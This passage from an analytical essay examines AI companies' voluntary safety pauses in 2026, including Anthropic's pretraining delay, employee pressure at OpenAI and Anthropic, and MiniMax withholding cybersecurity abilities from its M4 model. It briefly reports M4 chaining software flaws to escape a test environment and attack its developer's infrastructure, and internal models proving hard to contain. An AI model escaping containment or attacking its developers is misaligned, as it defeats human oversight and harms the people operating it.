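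Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over competitors. Amodei said the aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to safety projects.

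The appendix on competitors would not have required this delay, because Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence of a long lead while describing the race as so close. The delay also makes the February argument look too broad. Anthropic had warned that pausing alone could make the world less safe, yet nine months later it decided that a short delay was worthwhile even if it acted alone. Both positions can be right if a six-month delay would do too much harm but a six-week delay would not. In that case, the company could promise short delays in advance, with a stated maximum, but it has not.

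Anthropic's voluntary limits are also weaker than those it wants in law. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks its proposals fall far short. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to align very capable systems, and a six-week delay can't settle that question.

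### Money as a motive for caution

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic's warnings serve its business, since describing a product as powerful enough to be dangerous also advertises it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's June call for an industry slowdown came days after it had reportedly filed for a stock market listing.

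The November delay fits this theory less well. Anthropic had already raised $81 billion in its share offering when it announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so the announcement could not have raised the offer price. The shares rose about 8% in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, citing Reuters). Investors were also reacting to Amodei's proposals for legislation, so the rise doesn't show that they liked the delay, but the delay evidently did not cause the share price to fall.

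A delay in pretraining also does Anthropic no commercial harm at first, because customers can keep using the current models. The harm would come later in 2027 if a competitor released a better model during the gap. Anthropic's willingness to delay again after that would be stronger evidence of its priorities than the first delay is.

### Pressure from employees

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their pauses within about five weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to build tools for "this sort of pacing across labs and across countries".

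The signatories, however, had asked the US government to support an international effort and had not demanded that their own employers stop. That summer's security incidents are a simpler explanation for the timing, although the letter may have made it easier for executives to call a stop without looking weak.

Several senior people had also left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. They may have left for reasons other than safety, but their departures show that OpenAI could lose people it would need for its new safeguards.

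Stronger evidence of internal pressure came on 24 November, when Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That last point also applies to Model 2.

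Anthropic announced its delay six days later. It had planned to start pretraining in November, so it may well have decided before the report appeared. But the employees would have made their case inside the company long before they spoke to a reporter, and Amodei's account of recruitment suggests why he would listen. Staff pressure and commercial interest are hard to separate when a company competes for researchers partly on its reputation for safety.

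Axios didn't report how many employees "many" means, and people who speak to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Yicai, Liu's outlet, asked in a headline the next day whether the story was a warning or marketing.

### MiniMax holds back part of M4

MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December, the day DeepSeek published its policy. MiniMax calls M4 the most intelligent model it has trained and says it is at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models. In tests, M4 found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and broke published encryption schemes. It also combined flaws to escape a test environment and attack MiniMax's infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its defences in response.

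MiniMax said it had restricted some abilities in the public version of M4 and would give them only to a limited group of "compliant domestic research institutions" (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). The restricted abilities are in cybersecurity, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, a directory entry based on the company's launch page. MiniMax plans to publish the weights only after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. In November it had used another model, which it called "internal-only", for research on breaking codes.

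No public document required MiniMax to do this. It had signed the Seoul commitments but published no thresholds, and under the Chinese alliance's pledge, open releases need only "appropriate safety measures". Under DeepSeek's policy, a model this strong would probably have needed a red-line analysis and a committee's approval.

The law may better explain why MiniMax restricted access to domestic institutions. China had introduced export controls on AI in October, and officials were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the best open models. Worry about misuse alone explains the restriction less well, since an attacker can be Chinese and a trustworthy security laboratory can be foreign. MiniMax also had a commercial reason to delay publishing the weights, because until it does, anyone who wants to use M4 has to buy access from the company.

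Reducing an ability before publishing the weights is a stronger precaution than filtering answers on a server, but outsiders can't tell how strong until they can download M4 and try to restore the ability. If MiniMax finds a serious problem and still publishes on schedule, the evaluations will have been a formality. A long delay would be better evidence that the evaluations influence the release, if MiniMax explained it.

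### The pauses nobody announces

Most of these cases are known because the companies chose to describe them. A company that crossed its own threshold and carried on would have strong reason to keep quiet, and few outsiders could find out. So the public can't compare the number of announced pauses with the number of times a pause was called for. A handful of cases from three companies in one year can't show how often a framework changes a decision, or whether Chinese or American companies are more willing to keep a commitment that hurts their business.

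The Astra case came closest to testing a written rule, and even there OpenAI acted before it had formally found that the rule applied. In most of the other cases, companies slowed down although no clause required it. Their leaders can be cautious voluntarily, but they are also free to reverse those decisions.

By early December, DeepSeek had no comparable record because its policy was only days old. The first real test will come when DeepSeek has a model at its highest level, a competitor is about to publish one nearly as strong, and the ethics committee has to decide whether the margin is wide enough.
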